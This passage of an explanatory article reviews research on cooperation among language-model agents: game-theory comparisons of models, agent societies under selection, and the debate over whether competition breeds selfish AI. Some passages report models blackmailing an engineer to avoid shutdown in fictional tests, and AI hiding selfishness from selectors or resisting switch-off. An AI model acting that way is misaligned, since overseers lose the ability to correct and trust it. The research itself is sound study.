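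### How much the developer explains

According to Affonso, the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. In the published averages for the 25 models, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance, but assigning the models to developers at random would account for 25 per cent on average because there are so many small groups.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the opponents. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to their partners in nearly the same way, cooperating 65 and 69 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and about 5 per cent after a partner defected. But their overall cooperation rates were 48.4 and 39.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 played only against fixed strategies, which cooperated in 66 per cent of the preceding rounds, while Haiku's opponents, which included other models, cooperated in 50 per cent.

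The same calculation shrinks the gap between Anthropic's larger and smaller models. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated 72 per cent of the time. Against the opponents each model actually faced, the models' rules imply cooperation rates of about 68 per cent for Opus and 37 per cent for Haiku. Against Haiku's opponents, Opus's rate would have been about 49 per cent, which cuts the gap from roughly 32 points to 12. This adjustment overcorrects, because some opponents cooperated more with Opus in response to its own cooperation. But it shows that the published rates depend on a model's opponents as well as on the model itself.

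The comparison also includes only one release of each model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5 Nano, from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent, reflects variation between games played by the same trained model, not variation between training runs. About two in eight of Piche and colleagues' training runs failed to produce cooperation, and nobody outside the companies knows whether repeated training runs of a commercial model would vary as much.

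Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, allow a somewhat better test. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) filled a grid with 625 copies of one model, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. They repeated this for nine open-weight models and found markedly different levels of cooperation under identical incentives. Two of the nine were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 edited to stop them refusing requests, and their cooperation over time differed systematically from that of the unedited versions. Because the edited and unedited versions in each pair come from the same original model, comparing them gives better evidence than comparing companies' models that changes after the initial training affect cooperation. However, it doesn't show that a developer's training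 makes models more cooperative in general.

Copies of Llama 4 also resembled each other more than people do. On the same kind of grid, their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for individual people.

### The same models under different rules

Two of the more cooperative models in the larger comparison hardly cooperated in another study. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four single-round social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. All the newer models defected consistently, in most cases every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time,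 except in the public-goods game, where it contributed in only about a fifth of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, and Gemini 3 Flash 57 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues' setup differed in at least two ways: their basic games had one round instead of ten, and they prompted each model to maximise its own points. Affonso planned to vary the goal in the prompt but didn't run those tests at scale, so it's not clear how much of the difference in cooperation between the studies comes from that instruction.

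The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation pay even for selfish players:

- **Repetition:** the same partners play again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose their move, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
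- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

The prisoner's dilemma in this study has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates. A contract can instead make cooperation the better move whatever the partner does. Suppose a player who defects must pay the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection.

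The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation of users gradually switching to whichever models earn more:

| Rule | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
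| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these rules, although the strongest version of the result for reputation also requires the earlier partners' records. Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium too. Knowing the equilibria helped little in predicting behaviour, as with the simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The fuller reputation records made cooperation slightly less common, perhaps because the models handled the extra information badly. Under the reputation rules, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

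With no added rule, selection drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, because the others exploited it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead drove out models that cooperated badly. A company that picks models by their earnings could therefore end up with cooperators or defectors, depending on the rules, without any change in training.

Differences between developers were also small in some conditions. Under repetition, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all had average payoffs between 0.59 and 0.65. Under contracts, average payoffs ranged from 0.56 for Claude, which was sometimes too generous to defectors, to 1.14 for Gemini without reasoning. Payments between players can push a model's score above 1. Each combination of models ran only three times, so averages over many combinations are more reliable than the result of any single pairing. These averages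 suggest that a ranking of developers by cooperation depends heavily on the rules their models play under.

### Models that reason before they answer

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two 2025 studies cited by Tewolde and colleagues, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and others, found that these models cooperate less and free-ride more. A plausible reason is that they are better at working out that defecting benefits them.

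*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model let *p* be the chance that its partner cooperates, and calculated an expected payoff of 3*p* for cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1 for defecting. It defected because defecting always has the higher expected payoff. The calculation is correct for one round, but it leaves out how the partner will respond in the next.

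The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the game. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with a generous partner than with an extortionate one. With it, the difference was 80 points. The reminder didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Qwen's short-sightedness therefore came partly from how it understood the task, and a better prompt can correct it.

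Other results in the same study go against the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. When models played a stranger once without knowing the stranger's reputation, the three reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the two instruction-tuned models 20 per cent. Reasoning models were also better on average at distinguishing between good and bad partners, although one of them, Olmo-3-7B-Think, barely distinguished between them. These are five small models from different developers, so any difference between the groups could also come from something other than reasoning.

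Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids that problem and shows little effect. In Affonso's games, turning reasoning on changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning. The Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model, also defected.

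Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training that taught the model to reason, however. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models without a reasoning mode now defect because developers train them on text that reasoning models wrote. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason from V3's base model. R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 in Affonso's games (36.6 per cent compared with 31.0), so training to reason doesn't reliably reduce cooperation, at least in this lineage.

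### Character or habit

A model with a cooperative disposition should cooperate even in situations that look nothing like the games its developer or a researcher used. Affonso's data are mixed on this. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, also had the lowest trust score, and Claude models scored high on both cooperation and trust. But Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time and had a trust score of 0.59, above the average for Claude models. Models that cooperated more also didn't generally demand less in bargaining. Cooperativeness may be several habits that coincide in some models rather than a single trait.

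Anthropic's research on training shows how a habit can pass for a disposition. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something harmful to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often each version took the harmful option. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

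| Additional training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better explanations of why to refuse | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of such explained refusals | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of refusals and used about a 28th of the text, even though the advice was about dilemmas facing the user, not the model. It also improved the model's behaviour more on a broader assessment of situations unlike those in the training data. Training on scenarios that resembled the test mainly improved results on the test. If the same holds for cooperation, a developer could raise a model's score in studies like Affonso's by training it on prisoner's dilemmas, without making it more cooperative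 elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues, who didn't study cooperation games, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic used the broader methods, which include documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI systems. In Affonso's final round, the three Claude models with the broader training cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. This is what one would expect if the broader training gave models a more general tendency to cooperate. But the four models differ in many other ways, and nobody planned the comparison as a test.

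Broader training has limits too. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the character as itself. Lindsey (2026), who leads work on interpreting the internals of Anthropic's models, is less optimistic overall. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of them. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, since most of what they tried first didn't generalise either.

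The models' explanations may also become less useful for distinguishing character from habit. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model may cooperate for a reason other than the fairness it mentions, or work out that the game is about to end without saying so.

Training experiments can test the cause more directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of desired behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about first. In research on bacteria, this design is called a historical difference experiment. To study cooperation the same way, researchers could give copies of one base model different documents about how to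 treat partners, train each version with several seeds, and then have them all play games that appear in none of the documents.

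## Societies of language-model agents run again from the same start

Researchers can also build a small society of agents from one released language model and start it many times. The weights are the same in every run, but the model samples different text, so each agent's strategy, memories and dealings with others differ too. The design resembles Lenski's twelve flasks, with prompts and memories in place of genes. Researchers can use it to test whether one trained model always produces the same kind of society, but not whether training produces cooperators.

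### The donor game

An early experiment of this kind, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024), used models that are now out of date. Vallinder and Hughes gave each of twelve agents 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents met in random pairs, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor gave up as much as it liked, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents switched roles after each round, and the experimenters arranged the pairings so that no agent could count on direct repayment.

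Giving could therefore benefit the giver only through reputation. A donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The agents did not know that the game lasted twelve rounds, so they could not plan to keep everything in the last one.

After each game, the six richest agents survived and six new ones joined them. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote its own strategy by modifying theirs. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

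If nobody gives anything, everyone ends the game with 10 units, and if everyone always gives everything, they end with an average of 30,720. Because gains compound, modest differences in generosity lead to large differences in wealth. If every donor gave 44 per cent, the final average would be about 238 units, and at 54 per cent it would be about 554.

Cooperation grew over the generations in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies but not in the other two. The agents' resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs, but only slightly in absolute terms, because the agents had given little to begin with. The Gemini 1.5 Flash runs varied, and in several of them cooperation rose before it collapsed.

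### A threshold drawn through five points

In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society ends in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

This is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it. If initial generosity had no effect, the three successful societies would still be the three most generous one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three runs out of five. The researchers also proposed the threshold after seeing the results. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent, so the researchers' statement that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities" is too strong.

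The first-generation average isn't purely a starting condition either, because it covers twelve rounds and already reflects how the agents reacted to each other. A better test would follow the method Blount used with frozen bacteria, saving the first generation's strategies from a successful run and a failed one and restarting each many times. If there is a threshold, nearly all the restarts from the successful run's generous first generation should succeed, and nearly all the others should fail. If later luck matters more, both sets of restarts should have mixed results.

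If the threshold is real, the experiment combines Beatty's two meanings of contingency. Random sampling determines how generous the first generation is, so the outcome can't be predicted from the model alone, and the first generation then determines where the society ends up.

One version of the game also let donors punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. The effect differed between models. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in only about one encounter in 1,700 and became richer on average. The threat of punishment may explain their improvement, but the Claude runs varied so much that luck could explain it too.

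### Selection or biased copying

A society can become more generous over the generations because generous agents survive more often (selection) or because new agents tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they have just read. The second process would raise generosity even if survival were random.

Suppose donations average 50 per cent in one generation. The six survivors average 52, and the six newcomers average 58, so the next generation's average is 55. Selection accounts for two of the five points, and biased copying for the other three. If the survivors had averaged 48 and the newcomers 62, the average would also have risen to 55, even though selection alone would have lowered it to 48.

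Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out biased copying. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The Claude agents' cooperation may therefore come more from how Claude tends to write strategies than from the success of generous agents.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, separated the two explanations with a neutral condition, which keeps the copying but makes survival random. The market's 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Their task was to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, whether or not it was correct. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one.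 Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, with instructions to vary the text but no hint of what would be profitable.

In the accuracy market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the token market wrong answers cost nothing, but every token of output cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. In the neutral condition there was no money, and two randomly chosen agents gave way each round to rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds:

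| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random. The rise in the neutral condition presumably occurred because Claude tends to add advice about careful working when it rewrites a prompt. It was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but ten runs can easily miss a real effect. Selection's share of the rise in the market is therefore probably closer to 27 points, the difference between 94 per cent accuracy there and 67 per cent in the neutral condition. It may be somewhat larger, because the neutral condition replaced more agents per round and so gave biased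 copying more opportunities. Selection had to overcome the same bias in the token market, so comparing the first and last rounds there understates its effect.

Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the longer answers in the accuracy market, which did not differ significantly from those in the neutral condition.

All ten runs in the accuracy market ended with higher accuracy and higher token use than any of the ten runs in the token market. If the markets had made no difference, all ten accuracy-market runs would have scored above the others on accuracy about one time in 185,000. The same model with the same initial prompt therefore evolved in opposite directions, depending on the payment rule and not on the seed.

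The experiment measured accuracy, and its agents never interacted, so it provides no direct evidence about cooperation. However, its neutral condition would be easy to add to the donor game by having a random half of the agents survive each generation. If donations still rose, the cause would be biased copying.

### Starting norms in a shared fishery

The societies in the donor game differed in their first generation only by chance. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, chose the starting point themselves. Their agents fished from a shared stock without knowing the formula that linked effort to long-run catch. They could punish each other, see how successful others were, and vote each round on a norm for the group. The stock R left after fishing grew by

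*r*R(1 − R/K)

where K is the most fish the lake can hold. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. At that point the lake replaces 5 per cent of its capacity per round in the harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) and 15 per cent in the rich one (*r* = 0.6). Agents also had to eat a fixed amount each round. A society's survival time ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved, so too much restraint could be as fatal as greed.

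Each agent began with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The researchers tested altruistic, selfish and mixed societies with seven models, running each combination ten times in each environment for at most 50 rounds. In the harsh environment, societies of larger models lasted longer if they began altruistic, while societies of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting norms. In the rich environment, altruistic societies of smaller models sometimes starved because they caught too little.

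The published statistics also show how much each factor mattered. The last row of the table is the remainder:

| Source of variation in survival time | Harsh | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting norms | 2% | 2% |
| Particular combination of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs with the same settings | 81% | 66% |

Most of the variation was among societies that had the same model, norms and environment. The differences between models, which Gupta and colleagues emphasise, were smaller, though they outweighed the average effect of starting norms. A ranking of models based on one society per model would therefore mostly reflect chance.

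Learning from successful neighbours did not reliably help societies last longer. In tests with three of the models, societies whose agents could neither see each other's success nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average, and those whose agents could only learn from others lasted 18. Selfish societies that could only vote lasted 38 rounds, and sometimes lasted longer than those that could both vote and learn. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when agents start out selfish, they copy whoever has just caught the most fish.

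### One world, ten times

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, November 2026) reports on ten runs of one society from identical initial conditions, the most thorough replay of a single society so far. The society had fifty agents, all running on a Qwen model. Each had a fixed persona, a memory it wrote for itself, and three ways to communicate: a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no task and faced no social dilemma.

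In every run, the agents contacted many others in the first hours, then dropped most of them and kept talking to a few. The researchers counted two agents as a lasting pair if they were in contact for at least seven hourly periods in a row. Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour, 32 were stable across the ten runs. One of the five unstable measures was the agents' tendency to favour others from their own region, so a single run could have suggested a regional preference that the next run would not show.

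Which agents paired up was partly repeatable across the ten worlds. About 1.9 times as many pairs formed in four or more worlds as expected by chance, even allowing for some agents having more lasting partners than others. Pairs were more likely to last if both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits when they first talked. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last.

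The researchers did not find this repeatability in the other configurations they tested. When the same fifty personas ran on Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs formed in three or more of ten worlds, compared with 21 expected by chance. Three other sets of personas, with five worlds each, also showed no excess over chance. For those sets, this is weak evidence that the effect was absent, because groups of five worlds from the original ten did not show it either.

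Alisch and colleagues then asked how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its persona and how much from its memory. They paired an agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona with each of twenty ordinary agents. In each pair they swapped either the personas or the memories, then gave the agents a set of personality tests. Either swap moved the recipient's scores about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. The figure may not hold generally, since all twenty pairs included the same authoritarian agent.

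They also restarted the world after swapping the memories and conversation histories of the authoritarian agent and an ordinary agent. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting by the end of its run. Given the authoritarian agent's history, the ordinary agent also did nothing for the next 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of it took 49 actions. The swap had a weaker effect on the authoritarian agent, which took only four actions with the ordinary agent's history.

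A society's past can therefore persist in its agents' memories even though the model's weights never change. A developer who tests a model with an empty memory may learn little about how it will behave after months of dealing with other agents. To test whether this applies to cooperation, researchers could move an agent, along with its memory, from a donor-game society where cooperation collapsed to one where it flourished, and see whether the agent kept defecting.

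### Will competition select for selfish AI?

Experiments with selection among agents also bear on a dispute about the long-term future of AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this, any more than a cuckoo intends to deceive. His argument has five premises:

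1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what exists.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection stronger than the efforts to keep AI safe.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, and the exceptions will not lead AI to cooperate with humans.

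The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that variation, inheritance and differences in success are enough for natural selection in a minimal sense, but object that dog breeding also meets these conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks establishes selection in the minimal sense and then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind. As long as people decide which systems to copy and which to discard, they argue, AI is domesticated, and its traits depend on what those people want.

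The donor game and the simulated market met the three conditions for selection by design, so they cannot show that the conditions hold outside the laboratory. They do show how little variation selection needs. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, only a paragraph of instructions evolved. In Hendrycks's example, which also varies the instructions, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will generally perform better. The memory transplants support the premise about inheritance, since an agent that receives another's memory also acquires some of its behaviour.

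None of these experiments tests whether competition will overpower safety efforts. To argue that it will, Hendrycks points to the move from transparent, rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because of customers, regulators and the cost of accidents. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but note that breeders domesticated animals without knowing about DNA.

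The token market's agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because the experimenters controlled all copying. Selection for low cost still produced agents that gave wrong answers nine times out of ten, which Pilgrim and colleagues compare to selfishness in Hendrycks's sense. No agent could have planned this, since none knew the payment rule. Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication does not guarantee safety, and give fighting dogs as an example. But the breeders of those dogs wanted aggression, while nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. The accuracy market fits their view better, because it rewarded correct answers and its agents gave them. Selection by customers may therefore protect only the qualities that customers check.

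Dishonest agents are harder to domesticate, because an AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness until it was safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how selection would make an AI selfish. This answers the argument from evolution, but they acknowledge that it does not answer the worry about deception.

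In the donor game, survival depended only on an agent's own wealth, and the prompt told agents to maximise it. Three Claude societies still became more generous, so competition for survival does not always erode cooperation. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a society of five small models in which every token uses energy and an agent shuts down when its energy runs out. When told to maximise the group's total energy, agents gave energy to revive others, and sometimes did not survive as a result. When told to maximise their own energy, they still rarely chose sabotage, though some of their advice to others was self-serving. But agents in this society were not copied, so selection could not act.

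Hendrycks thinks AI agents may well learn to reciprocate with each other, but argues that they will leave humans out once humans have little to offer in return. Even a perfectly cooperative donor-game society would not refute him, because all the donors and recipients in these experiments were AI agents with equal means. A closer test would add participants that need donations but can return almost nothing, and check whether the agents stayed generous towards them for ten generations.

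Like the other side, Boudry and Friederich would expect selfish agents to evolve, and to resist attempts to switch them off, if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They call this going feral, and add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Boudry has since returned to the subject in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, prompted by a new paper from three prominent researchers in evolutionary biology and AI. He takes the evolutionary argument more seriously than the better-known one that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself, because Darwinian selection is already known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.
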